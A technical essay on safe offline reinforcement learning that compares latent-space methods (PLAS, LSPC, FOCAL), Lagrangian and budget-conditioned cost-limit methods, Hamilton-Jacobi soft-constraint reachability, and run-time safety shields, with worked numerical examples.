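The left-hand term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the action, and the right-hand term is the penalty. The penalty is zero if the encoder outputs the standard normal for every action, but then the code carries no information about the action. A code number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 carries a lot of information but has a penalty of 3.8. Training therefore produces such precise codes only where they improve the accuracy of the rebuilt action enough to outweigh the penalty. Koirala and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.5.

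*PLAS* (Zhou, Bajracharya and Held, 2020) uses a CVAE to keep an offline policy close to its data. The policy outputs a code, which the decoder converts into an action. Each number in the code is limited to ±2, a range that covers 95% of a standard normal distribution, so that the decoder will mostly produce actions like the recorded ones. The usual alternative is to penalize the policy for diverging from recorded behaviour. Zhou and colleagues object that this penalty competes with reward during training and can be too restrictive when the recorded actions are diverse. With a CVAE, the policy can choose any code within the limits, even one that decodes to an action that is rare in the data.

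PLAS has no safety component. LSPC adds one by training the decoder mainly on actions with low safety cost. It also confines the latent code to a much narrower range than PLAS does.

### How LSPC works

LSPC first learns a reward critic by expectile regression and a cost critic by a reversed version of it, with the expectile parameter set to 0.7 for both. The cost critic predicts the discounted total of future costs.

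The CVAE then learns to imitate recorded actions, each with the weight

$$w_c(s,a)=\exp\!\big(\lambda\,[\,V_c(s)-Q_c(s,a)\,]\big)$$

Q_c is the predicted cost of the action, and V_c is the cost critic's value for the state. This is advantage-weighted regression with the sign flipped, so lower-cost actions get more weight. In the main experiments, λ is 2, and Koirala and colleagues cap the weights at 200. The decoder therefore learns mostly from actions that were careful compared with others in the data. If every recorded driver passed cyclists too closely, the decoder would learn to pass them slightly less closely.

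Particularly for the driving tasks, Koirala and colleagues also give zero weight to any recorded step whose predicted cost exceeds 0.02. If a violation has a cost of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, this cutoff excludes an action that leads to a certain violation up to 389 steps later. By the calculation in the previous section, FISOR's feasibility test covers violations up to 324 steps ahead. So on driving tasks, the adjustable method starts with a filter at least as strict as FISOR's, and the adjustment applies only to the steps that remain.

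Koirala and colleagues derive two policies from the trained decoder. The conservative one, **LSPC-S**, randomly draws a code whose numbers all lie between −ε and ε, then decodes it. It does not take reward into account.

**LSPC-O** uses an additional encoder, μ, to choose the code. This encoder receives only the state, since no action exists yet at run time. A squashing function, tanh, keeps every number it outputs between −ε and ε. With the decoder frozen, training adjusts μ to maximize

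$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\exp\!\big(\zeta A_r(s,a)\big)\,\log p(a\mid s,z)\big],\qquad z\sim\mu(z\mid s)$$

where A_r is the reward advantage and ζ = 2. This is advantage-weighted regression again, except that the policy can reproduce a rewarding action only as closely as the decoder and the permitted codes allow.

Suppose the code is a single number z, and near a school the decoder turns it into a target speed of 10 + 8z metres per second. With ε = 0.25, the permitted speeds run from 8 to 12 m/s. LSPC-S picks among them at random and averages 10. If driving faster earns more reward, LSPC-O drives at close to 12. Raising ε to 0.6 widens the range to 5.2–14.8 m/s. LSPC-S still averages 10, but LSPC-O now drives at nearly 15. The boundary affects LSPC-O more because maximizing reward tends to push its choices to the edge of the permitted range.

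In the experiments the code has 32 numbers and ε is 0.25. For LSPC-O, Koirala and colleagues relaxed ε to 0.6 on all the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks except AntRun to improve its performance against competing methods, which they justified by the method's advantage in keeping costs low. That is a reasonable way to use an adjustable boundary, but the designer has to know how much the policy violates the constraint before deciding whether there is room to relax the boundary. Measuring this takes a few test episodes in a simulator, but on a real machine it requires the risky trials that offline learning was supposed to avoid. Brahmanage and Kumar make a related objection that the published scores come from a procedure that allows choosing the best policy seen during training, which assumes access to a simulator.

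### What ε measures

A small ε doesn't mean that an action is very probably safe, even though Koirala and colleagues describe the permitted codes as a high-probability region of the latent space. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that ε doesn't work like a confidence level.

A standard normal variable falls between −0.25 and 0.25 with probability 0.197. A code of 32 independent numbers lies in the box only if all of them fall in that range, which has probability 0.197³², or about 3 × 10⁻²³. The table gives the same calculation for the relaxed setting and for the limit that Zhou and colleagues used.

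| Limit on each number | Share of the distribution, 1 number | 2 numbers | 32 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 20% | 4% | 3 × 10⁻²³ |
| ±0.6 | 45% | 20% | 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| ±2 | 95% | 91% | 23% |

To hold half the distribution in 32 dimensions, the box would have to extend to ±2.3.

Probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume, is high throughout the ±0.25 box. It is highest at the centre, and even at the corners it is 37% of that maximum. But the box is so small that it contains almost none of the total probability. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) explains why this happens whenever there are many dimensions. Each number in a random code is probably fairly close to 0, but all 32 are very unlikely to be close to 0 at once. Most codes lie about √32 ≈ 5.7 from the centre, where the density is some nine million times lower but there is vastly more volume. No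 code in the box is more than 1.4 from the centre.

*VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) discusses the same effect in variational autoencoders. For LSPC, it would mean that hardly any of the decoder's training codes came from the box. Koirala and colleagues worry that codes far from the centre may decode to out-of-distribution actions because training codes are less dense there. But if all 32 numbers matter, the decoder also has to interpolate inside the box.

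The decoder may not use all of the code numbers. Variational autoencoders often leave some unused because the penalty discourages using them, and a driving action has only two values, steering and acceleration. If the decoder uses two code numbers, the ±0.25 box holds 4% of the distribution, and training would have covered it well. The meaning of ε therefore depends on how many code numbers the decoder uses, which can differ between tasks and training runs.

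Even if the box held exactly 95% of the distribution, an action from it would not be 95% likely to be safe, because the distribution describes which actions are common in the reweighted data, and common actions can still be dangerous. The centre of the box can also be a poor choice. In the earlier example, drivers split evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. In the simplest arrangement, negative codes decode to steering left and positive codes to steering right. The decoder's output changes continuously, so codes near 0 decode to steering straight at the obstacle, and a smaller ε concentrates the policy on those codes. This problem doesn't arise when the good actions form a single cluster, as with the speeds near the school.

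ε controls how far the policy can move from the decoder's default action. This is still a useful setting, and Koirala and colleagues found in one driving task that raising ε increased both reward and cost. But they acknowledge that they have no theory linking ε to cost, so a designer can't calculate the right value from a safety requirement.

### Where the safety comes from

Since ε only limits deviation from the decoder's default behavior, LSPC's safety depends on what default the decoder has learned. Koirala and colleagues tested this by reversing the roles, training the CVAE to imitate high-reward actions and using the additional encoder to reduce cost. The task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged runner incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit.

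With a small ε, the encoder failed to learn to reduce cost effectively, because the box contained mainly fast, rewarding actions. A larger ε reduced cost somewhat, but also reduced reward. The setting's effect was therefore reversed too, and the designer had to widen the region to make the policy safer. Koirala and colleagues warn that widening it much further risks out-of-distribution actions. They conclude that the decoder should learn safety and the encoder reward, which also leaves LSPC-S available as a cautious backup. The experiment covered only one task and 300,000 training steps, compared with a million for some of their other runs, but the result follows from the design, because a small box keeps the policy close to its default, which helps only if the default is safe.

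LSPC-O often had higher costs than LSPC-S, although in theory it should be as safe because both choose codes from the same kind of box. Koirala and colleagues attribute this to errors in the decoder. If 1% of the codes in the box decode to unsafe actions that earn a high reward, LSPC-S, which picks codes at random, takes about ten such actions in 1,000 steps. Training LSPC-O for reward can lead it to those codes, and it may then take an unsafe action at nearly every step. The weights in its training formula depend only on reward, so a driver in the data who gained time by driving unsafely counts as a good example, and only the decoder and the box keep LSPC-O from copying that driver.

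For this reason, a decoder that is safe enough for LSPC-S may not be safe enough for LSPC-O. Koirala and colleagues varied λ, which controls how strongly the CVAE favours low-cost actions. On two tasks, LSPC-S stayed under the cost limit at λ = 1, 2 and 4, and usually earned more reward at the lower values. LSPC-O also earned more reward with a lower λ, but its costs rose enough to risk making it unsafe. Replacing the lopsided regression with an ordinary average had a similar effect. ε is therefore only one of several controls on caution, and whether a given value is safe can depend on the decoder.

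LSPC's safety carried over to unfamiliar roads in simulation. Koirala and colleagues trained one policy on easy roads with sparse traffic and another on hard roads with dense traffic, then tested both on other combinations of road and traffic without retraining. The policy trained on easy roads earned less reward on more complex roads with denser traffic, but both policies stayed under all the cost limits. This is encouraging, although every test used the same driving simulator.

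### FOCAL: a region that changes with the state

LSPC uses the same ε in every state, so it restricts a car on an empty road as much as one beside a cliff. Keswani and colleagues address this with FOCAL (feasibility-optimized conditional actor learning), which widens the range of codes in states that look safe and narrows it near danger. FOCAL combines a CVAE with the kind of feasibility critic that FISOR uses. Its CVAE produces an action in one decoder pass, whereas FISOR's diffusion model needs several denoising steps. On a simulated walking robot, 1,000 steps took FOCAL 1.43 seconds and FISOR about 18.

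FOCAL has no additional encoder. It trains a single CVAE to rebuild recorded actions while shifting them in a useful direction. Writing a for the recorded action and â for the rebuilt one, the quantity to minimize is

$$\text{feasible state:}\ \ \|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a)\qquad\quad \text{infeasible state:}\ \ \|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a)$$

plus the usual CVAE penalty. In a feasible state, training moves the rebuilt action towards higher predicted reward until the squared distance from the recorded action outweighs the gain. If λ_r is 0.5 and predicted reward rises by 0.4 per unit of action, the best rebuilt action lies 0.1 away from the recorded one. In an infeasible state, training moves it towards lower predicted danger instead. Recorded actions that leave the feasible region play no part in training the policy.

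Keswani and colleagues deliberately left a danger term out of the formula for feasible states. The recorded action already passes the feasibility test, and they argue that reducing its danger further could push the policy into the interior of the feasible region and reduce reward. This choice avoids excessive strictness, but it means a step towards reward can cross the boundary. They prove a limit on how far it can cross, and the limit grows with λ_r, so λ_r also adjusts how cautious the policy is. Their proof covers the actions that training aims for but not those that the decoder produces at run time.

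FOCAL also avoids the exponential weights that LSPC and FISOR use, and Keswani and colleagues calculate how much these weights magnify the critic's errors. Suppose the error in the advantage follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ_A, and T is the temperature. The standard deviation of the policy update, relative to its average size, is then

$$\sqrt{e^{\sigma_A^2/T^2}-1}$$

If σ_A equals T, this ratio is 1.3. It rises to 7.3 if the error doubles and to 90 if the error triples, while the corresponding bound on the standard deviation in FOCAL doubles or triples. The comparison somewhat favours FOCAL because it assumes uncapped weights, and practical programs cap them. FOCAL's bound also includes a factor that depends on the network and could be large, so the proof shows that FOCAL's noise grows more slowly with the error, but not that it is smaller at any given error.

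At run time, FOCAL draws 16 codes from a normal distribution centred on 0, with the spread

$$\sigma(s)=\mathrm{clip}\big(-V_h(s),\ \sigma_{\min},\ 1\big)$$

where V_h(s) is the feasibility critic's value for the state and σ_min is 0.1. "Clip" means that any value below 0.1 becomes 0.1 and any value above 1 becomes 1. A state with V_h = −0.8 gets a spread of 0.8, one with V_h = −0.3 gets 0.3, and every infeasible state gets 0.1. FOCAL decodes the 16 codes, discards the actions that the critic rates as infeasible, and takes the one with the highest predicted reward among the rest. If none remain, it takes the least dangerous.

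FOCAL uses the same two-valued violation function as FISOR, −1 for safe states and 25 for unsafe ones, so the exact value of any feasible state is −1. Intermediate values such as −0.8 and −0.3 don't measure distance from danger. They can arise because expectile regression blends the safe and dangerous actions recorded in a state. With FOCAL's published settings and a perfectly trained critic, V_h is about −0.8 if one recorded action in 15 leads to an unavoidable violation at the next step and the others are safe, and about −0.3 if one in five does. Once about a quarter of the recorded actions are that dangerous, the spread falls to its minimum. The region therefore narrows where the recorded drivers often made serious mistakes. This is a sensible warning sign, but it depends on the drivers as well as the road.

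Keswani and colleagues compared the adaptive spread with three fixed ones on four tasks, keeping everything else the same. Each cell gives normalized reward, then normalized cost.

| Spread | AntVelocity | CarGoal1 | CarRun | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.81 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 0.74 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 1.43 | 0.75 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 1.33 |
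| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 1.36 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 1.26 |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 0.76 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 1.63 | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.80 |

Only the adaptive spread stayed under the cost limit on all four tasks, and it earned at least as much reward as any fixed spread that was also safe. This is the best direct evidence that the size of the region should depend on the state, but it is still weak. FOCAL's cost on DroneRun has a standard deviation of 0.38 across three training runs, which is larger than the gap between the adaptive spread and σ = 1.0.

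A narrower region may not always be safer. Among the fixed spreads tested on DroneRun, reducing the spread from 1.0 to 0.1 raised the cost from 0.80 to 1.33, probably because codes drawn close together decode to nearly identical actions, which leaves the critic little to choose from. More candidates did help on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where going from one to 16 cut the normalized cost from 0.40 to zero and raised the reward from 0.50 to 0.83.

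The two wider settings gave almost the same rewards, probably because they are more alike than they look. FOCAL's program, which builds on LSPC's, also limits every number in the code to ±0.5. This reduces a nominal spread of 1.0 to about 0.43 and a spread of 0.5 to about 0.36, so the adaptive range from 0.1 to 1 is closer to fourfold than tenfold. In test episodes, the spread was also at one end of its range or the other in 50% of the states that the policy visited on Hopper and 61% on DroneRun.

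Both the spread and the choice among candidates rely on the feasibility critic, so if the critic wrongly rates a state as safe, that state gets a wide range of codes and a lenient check on the resulting actions. On three tasks where violations occurred, Keswani and colleagues found that the critic had rated the chosen action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation in the same episode.

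## The case for a cost limit as the setting

FISOR's M, LSPC's ε and FOCAL's λ_r all change how cautious a policy is, but a designer cannot tell from their values how many violations to expect. A cost limit provides that information, and an engineer can write it into a specification, for example as "at most ten minutes a day above the recommended temperature".

The argument works best for costs that add up and that people already tolerate in small amounts. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) gives several examples. Battery makers recommend temperature and charge ranges to slow ageing, and a car that briefly leaves those ranges to meet an urgent demand for power loses some battery life. Helicopter engines have torque and temperature limits that a pilot may need to exceed in a forced landing, so a policy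 that never exceeded them might protect the engine but crash the helicopter.

Yu and colleagues complained that a suitable limit varies from task to task, but supporters of cost limits see this as a reason to have the setting. Bai, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the same system may face different safety requirements in different places, so its operators need to be able to change the limit. The harder problem is to train a policy that keeps to whatever limit the designer chooses.

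### The Lagrangian method

Most methods with a cost limit turn the two goals into one by putting a price on violations. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and training looks for the solution to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C] - d\big)$$

For a fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ subtracted from the reward for every unit of cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how two critics guide the policy, one towards actions with more reward than usual and the other away from actions with more cost than usual. After each round of trials, the program compares the measured cost C_k with the limit and adjusts the price:

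$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d)\big\}$$

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would reward violations. If training converges, the final λ is the extra reward the policy could earn if the designer raised the limit by one unit.

Often λ doesn't settle. Suppose d = 10 and η = 0.05, and λ = 1.2 would hold the cost at exactly 10. Training starts at λ = 0, and the first three rounds have costs of 30, 24 and 15, which raise λ to 1, then 1.7, then 1.95. Because λ is now well above 1.2, the cost keeps falling after it reaches 10, and the policy gives up reward for more safety than the limit requires. λ comes down only while the cost is under the limit. By the time λ reaches 1.2, the cost is far too low, so λ keeps falling and the cost then climbs back over the limit.

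Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The update rule adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and this makes the cost and the multiplier swing a quarter of a cycle apart. Their remedy, also from control engineering, adds one term for how far the cost is over the limit now and another for how fast it is rising, so the multiplier can react before errors accumulate. This damped the swings in their experiments.

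When the limit is zero, the rule can never lower λ, because costs are never negative and so neither is C_k − 0. If a policy commits many violations early in training, λ stays high even if the policy later becomes perfectly safe. If some violations are unavoidable, λ grows without bound. Some researchers still choose a zero limit. *AutoCost* (2023), for example, tries to get ordinary cost-limit methods down to zero violations.

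Programmers can cap the price, but the cap has to be very high if safety is always to outrank reward. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a sufficient value:

$$\lambda > \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{T} H\, P}$$

R_max is the highest reward for one step, T is how many steps ahead the violation may lie, H is the smallest difference between two costs, and P is the probability of the rarest violation that counts. If the reward is at most 1 per step, each violation has a cost of 1 and γ = 0.99, then λ has to exceed about 27,000 for a violation 100 steps ahead that happens with probability 0.01. With λ that large, an error of 0.001 in the cost critic counts as much as 27 units of reward, and the largest possible discounted reward return is 100. A cost limit therefore works better as a setting when it is well above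 zero.

### Steadier training near the limit

Two recent methods try to stop the swings by changing what happens close to the limit. Both learn by live trials.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, start from the complaint that many penalties switch on only once the policy has exceeded the limit. Their method, IP3O, pays a small bonus for staying under it. If x is the predicted cost minus the limit, the penalty is a fixed factor η (here the size of the penalty, not a step size) times

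$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{when } x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\,\big(e^{x/\alpha} - 1\big) & \text{when } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Above the limit, f is a penalty that grows with the excess. Below it, f is negative, which makes it a bonus that levels off at α. If the bonus kept growing, it would reward a robot for staying as far as possible from every hazard, even if it never reached its goal.

The bonus also shifts the cost at which the policy settles. The paper doesn't give the size of this shift, but it can be derived in one line of calculus. Let λ* be the optimal multiplier from the Lagrangian method. If η is larger than λ*, the best trade-off between reward and bonus lies about α ln(η/λ*) below the limit. With α = 0.5 and η twice λ*, the gap is 0.35 units of cost, and with α = 1 and η twenty times λ*, it is 3. So α works as a safety margin, but the size of the margin also depends on λ*, which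 the designer doesn't know in advance. This fits Hazra and colleagues' results on two simulated running robots with the limit fixed at 25, where lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations. They used a different α for each of their three groups of tasks.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, keep the multiplier and add a correction that works only while the policy is over the limit. They make two separate complaints about existing methods. The multiplier reacts late to violations, and the penalty treats every excess alike, although some are much easier to undo than others. Write g for the excess cost and ‖∇g‖ for how steeply it changes as the policy's parameters change. The shortest way back to the limit then has length of about g/‖∇g‖. With an excess of 10, a policy whose cost changes by 20 per unit of parameter change needs to move only 0.5,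 while one whose cost changes by 2 needs to move 5. CSPO uses the price

$$\lambda + \frac{\alpha\, g}{\|\nabla g\|^2} \quad \text{while } g > 0$$

and plain λ otherwise. In the steep case the extra price is 0.025α, and in the flat case it is 2.5α. The correction is therefore gentle where a large step would overshoot, and it vanishes as soon as the policy is back under the limit, whereas λ stays high for some time.

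On nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, CSPO's final cost was below the limit on all nine, compared with five for a standard Lagrangian method. But CSPO depends on a good estimate of ∇g, which Belouadah and colleagues say becomes noisy when violations are rare or sudden. It also has its own setting, α, which is the share of the excess cost that each correction is meant to remove. They set α to 0.85 for running robots and 0.3 for navigation, and also propose a rule that adjusts it automatically based on the size of the excess.

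Both methods have difficulty with a cost limit of zero, because the theory behind them assumes that some policy can keep its cost strictly below the limit, and no policy has a cost below zero.

Lagrangian methods normally measure the current policy's cost by running it, but a program that learns offline from recorded data has to rely on a cost critic's estimates. The critic evaluates a policy that keeps changing in response to the Lagrange multiplier, and the multiplier is itself adjusted using the critic's estimates. Brahmanage and Kumar attribute the unstable training of offline Lagrangian methods to this feedback loop.

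### Policies that take the limit as an input

Training with a multiplier produces a policy for one limit, so changing the limit means retraining. Several offline methods avoid this by giving the policy the limit as an input along with the state, so an operator can change the limit at any time.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (2023) introduced the design that later methods followed. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, and Bai and colleagues describe it in full. The network predicts the next action from the recent states and actions and two numbers, the reward and the cost that the rest of the episode should bring. During training, these are the reward and cost that actually followed in the recording. At run time the operator sets them, for instance to a reward of 300 and a cost of 10. With unlimited data, the network would choose each action with the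 same probability as the recorded drivers, multiplied by the factor by which that action raised or lowered the chance of ending with exactly that reward and cost.

The operator can request a combination of reward and cost that rarely occurs in the data. Bai and colleagues derive a bound on how far the results can stray from the request. It grows with the square of the episode's length and with 1/p, where p is the share of recorded episodes that ended as requested, so the bound is looser for rarer outcomes. Operators want high reward at low cost, which is rare in a difficult dataset. The training also treats both the requested reward and the requested cost as targets, whereas a cost limit is a ceiling. A policy given a target cost of 10 is not trained to keep the cost to 6, even when 6 would be enough.

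Later methods handle the limit in different ways:

- **CAPS** (2025) trains several policies with different balances of reward and cost, and switches between them according to the limit in force. This makes the limit a selector, so its range depends on how varied the trained policies are.
- **CCAC** (2025) gives the limit directly to a single policy. It first trains a variational autoencoder, like LSPC, which adds to the computing time.
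- **RCDT** (2026), by Bai and colleagues, adds a Lagrangian-style cost penalty to the transformer's training, with a weight that adjusts itself. It also gives recorded episodes with a good balance of reward and cost more influence, and uses a critic to steer the policy towards higher reward.
- **SDGD** (2026) plans a stretch of future states and actions with a diffusion model that takes the limit as an input. A separate reward predictor then nudges the plan towards more reward. The operator can change the limit in the middle of an episode, because the program keeps replanning.

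The nudge in SDGD can counteract the limit when high-reward behaviour also tends to have a high cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lower the reward of any recorded stretch that has a violation in its first few steps, and train the reward predictor on the altered rewards. They single out those steps because the machine carries them out before it replans, while replanning can still remove a later violation. They also tested the more obvious design, in which a cost predictor steers the plan away from danger, but its predictions on partly formed plans correlated only weakly and unstably with the true cost.

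All of these methods make the limit easy to change, but the policy may exceed a limit if the network hasn't learned well how to act under it. This can happen when few recorded episodes illustrate that limit.

### Budget-conditioned reachability

In March 2026, Brahmanage and Kumar proposed budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL), a method that gives the caution setting a definite meaning. It takes the idea of a feasible region from hard-constraint methods and applies it to a total cost. At each step, it determines which actions leave enough of the budget to finish.

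It first needs the **lowest attainable future cost**, the expected discounted cost from a state if the policy cared about nothing except keeping it low:

$$V_c^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big] \qquad\quad Q_c^*(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_c^*(s')\big]$$

Q_c* is the same quantity after taking action a. If the remaining budget is b, the **permitted actions** are those with

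$$Q_c^*(s,a) \le b$$

A ship might have a choice of three headings, whose lowest attainable future costs are 0, 4 and 12. A budget of 10 permits the first two headings, and a budget of 3 permits only the first. The policy takes the permitted heading with the most reward.

The cost critic here estimates the cost of the safest possible behaviour, which doesn't depend on the policy in training. The program can therefore train the critic once, before anything else. Since there is no penalty weight either, the loop between weight, critic and policy disappears. Zheng and colleagues' objection to cost critics is also much weaker here, because a small error that spoils a test against zero hardly matters in a test against a limit of 10, though it matters again as the limit approaches zero.

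The budget still has to be updated after each step. The obvious rule is to subtract the cost just incurred and divide the remainder by γ, since later costs are discounted. This works if nothing is random, but otherwise it can leave the policy with no permitted action.

Suppose there is no discounting and the budget is 7. An action costs 1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states, whose lowest attainable future costs are 2 and 8. These average 5, so Q_c* is 6 and the action is permitted. Subtracting the action's exact cost leaves a budget of 6 in either state. That is enough in the first state, but the lowest attainable cost in the second is 8, so no action there passes the test.

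Brahmanage and Kumar replace subtraction with **soft budget tracking**:

$$b' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{b - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

The new budget is the minimum that the next state requires plus the amount that was to spare. In the example, good luck leads to the first state, where the budget is 2 + 1 = 3, and bad luck leads to the second, where it is 8 + 1 = 9. Both budgets are sufficient, and their average is 6, the amount exact subtraction would have left.

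The starting budget works the same way. If the limit is 7 and episodes begin equally often in an easy state that needs 1 and a hard one that needs 5, the average need is 3, which leaves 4 to spare. The policy gets that 4 on top of what each state needs, so it starts with 5 in the easy state and 9 in the hard one.

By the theorem, if the limit d is at least the average need at the start, any policy that takes only permitted actions always has one available, and its expected discounted cost is at most d. In the example, the cost of the step plus the average new budget is 1 + 6 = 7, which equals the old budget. This equality holds at every step, and budgets never fall below zero, so the expected total cannot exceed the starting budget.

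The theorem does not limit the cost of any single episode. In the example, a policy that uses its whole budget has a cost of 4 in a lucky episode and 10 in an unlucky one. Each further unlucky outcome raises the budget, so the cost of a sufficiently unlucky episode can far exceed d.

Soft tracking can also be stricter than the limit requires. Suppose the lucky state offers a rewarding action whose lowest possible future cost is 4, and the only future cost available in the unlucky state is its minimum, 8. A policy that takes the rewarding action has an average cost of 1 + (4 + 8)/2 = 7, which meets the limit. Soft tracking forbids the action because the budget in the lucky state is 3. Each outcome gets the same slack, and slack left unused in one can't be used in the other. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their constraint may be stricter than the original one, though the loss was small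 in their grid-world test.

Training pairs each recorded step with a random budget between Q_c*(s,a) and the largest possible total cost, which is 100 if each step costs at most 1 and γ is 0.99. A reckless step with a Q_c* of 40 therefore serves as an example only for budgets from 40 to 100. This method uses every recorded step, whereas FISOR gives zero weight to actions that leave the feasible region. The rest of the training is standard, with expectile regression for the reward critic and advantage-weighted regression for the policy. Both the critic and the policy take the budget as an extra input, so one trained policy can be used with any limit.

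This program differs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem uses the true values of V_c* and Q_c*, while the program uses estimates, so a critic that is too optimistic allows actions that the true values would forbid. The theorem also assumes that the policy never takes a forbidden action. The program doesn't check this at run time and instead relies on the policy staying close to its training examples, all of which were permitted. Brahmanage and Kumar report that they needed no extra penalty.

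Brahmanage and Kumar's results suggest how large the first gap is. Soft tracking and exact subtraction are the same rule when the environment is deterministic and the critic is accurate. They treat the driving simulator as deterministic, yet on an easy road with sparse traffic the policy earned a normalized reward of 0.70 with exact subtraction and 0.38 with soft tracking. Differences between starting states may explain part of the gap in reward, but errors in the critic are a likely cause.

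The method works less well with several limits at once than Brahmanage and Kumar suggest. They keep a separate budget for each kind of cost and permit only actions that pass every test. But each test assumes a policy chosen to limit only that cost. A delivery drone may be able to finish within its collision budget by flying a long detour, or within its battery budget by flying straight, but have no route that does both. Its starting state would then pass every test, even though the drone could not finish without exceeding one of its budgets.

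Brahmanage and Kumar also tested BCRL on about two years of recorded ship traffic in the Singapore Strait, with a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. In the busiest fifth of situations, the human captains had such an encounter 30% of the time. BCRL had one 26% of the time and reached its destination in 88% of the tests. LSPC lowered the rate to 17% but reached its destination in only 23% of the tests, and CCAC lowered it to 11% but never reached its destination. The other ships repeated their recorded courses and could not react to the policy's ship, so the encounter rates are hard to apply to a real strait.

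### A limit on violation time in the worst case

When an average isn't good enough, a designer with a reliable model of the machine can set a budget that holds in every episode. Mballo and colleagues add such a budget to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Their method has hard rules, which must hold at every moment, and soft rules, which the machine may break for at most Q seconds in total. It computes every starting state from which the machine can reach its target within these rules, despite any wind or other disturbance within a stated range.

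The calculation treats the remaining budget as an extra state variable, which counts down while the machine is breaking a soft rule. This exact subtraction failed in the example above, but it works here because the method plans for the worst outcome. If an action has a cost of 1 now and a need of 2 or 8 afterwards, the method would require a budget of 9 before permitting it, while BCRL permits it with 6. The extra 3 is needed to guarantee that every episode stays within its budget.

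Mballo and colleagues give the example of a small aircraft that has to land within one second, touching down at no more than 1 m/s. Its speed must never exceed 15 m/s, and it should stay below 10 m/s to limit wear. At 10 m/s it can descend at most 10 m in that second. If it may exceed the recommended speed for 0.6 seconds, it can descend up to 13 m, before allowing for braking and wind, so it can land from higher up. They prove that the set of safe starting states never shrinks as the budget Q grows. Their calculation also gives the smallest budget that each starting state needs, so a designer can see what a stricter limit would rule out before choosing one.

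In a second example, an airliner has lost its engines and is gliding down to land. The recommended speeds are 66 to 78 m/s, and the true limits are 61 and 83 m/s. From heights above about 22 metres, the aircraft can land safely only by leaving the recommended range for a while. A method that treated the recommendation as a hard constraint would find no safe landing from those heights.

As is usual for this kind of reachability, the guarantee requires the equations of motion and a bound on the disturbance, and it is computed on a grid. The first example has only two state variables, height and speed, but adding the budget as a third brings the grid to 18 million points. The budget also measures only time, so half a second at 10.1 m/s uses as much of it as half a second at 14.9 m/s.

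At Q = 0, the safe starting states are exactly those of the standard method with only hard constraints. This is because an aircraft's speed changes continuously, so it can't exceed a limit without spending some time above it, and a budget of zero allows no time above the limit.

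## The case for checking each action at run time

FISOR, LSPC and the cost-limit methods all train a single policy both to earn reward and to stay safe. Supporters of run-time checking instead train the policy only to earn reward, and have a separate component, the safety filter, check each action it proposes and replace any that looks unsafe. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GUARDIAN* that the goals of reward and safety can conflict when a single policy pursues both, which destabilizes its training. A policy behind a filter can explore freely, because the filter stops unsafe actions before they reach the machine.

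The split also makes safety easier to verify. A neural network policy is hard to analyse, but the engineer only has to analyse the filter, which can be much simpler. One filter can serve many tasks, as long as the machine and its safety rules stay the same.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for this approach. It defines a perfect filter as one that replaces an action only if the action could take the machine out of the feasible region. It proves that the best policy behind such a filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never breaks a rule, because the filter removes only actions that no safe policy could take. Real filters are approximations, and each has a setting that determines how early it overrides the policy.

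### Shields

A shield makes a yes-or-no decision about each action. The first shields worked on systems with finitely many states, where a program can check every case. For a machine with continuous position and speed, a common design tests whether the machine could still recover:

1. Predict the state one step after the proposed action.
2. Predict what would happen if a trusted backup controller took over from there.
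3. If the backup would reach a state known to be safe for good, such as a standstill, without breaking a rule on the way, carry out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, carry out the backup's action.

The car from earlier travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop. A shield checks the policy's proposed action ten times a second, with full braking as the backup. If the policy proposes to keep its speed, the car will travel 2 m before the next check. The shield allows this 43 m from the obstacle, since 41 m will remain, but brakes at 41 m because only 39 m would remain. Each approval confirms that full braking will still work at the next check.

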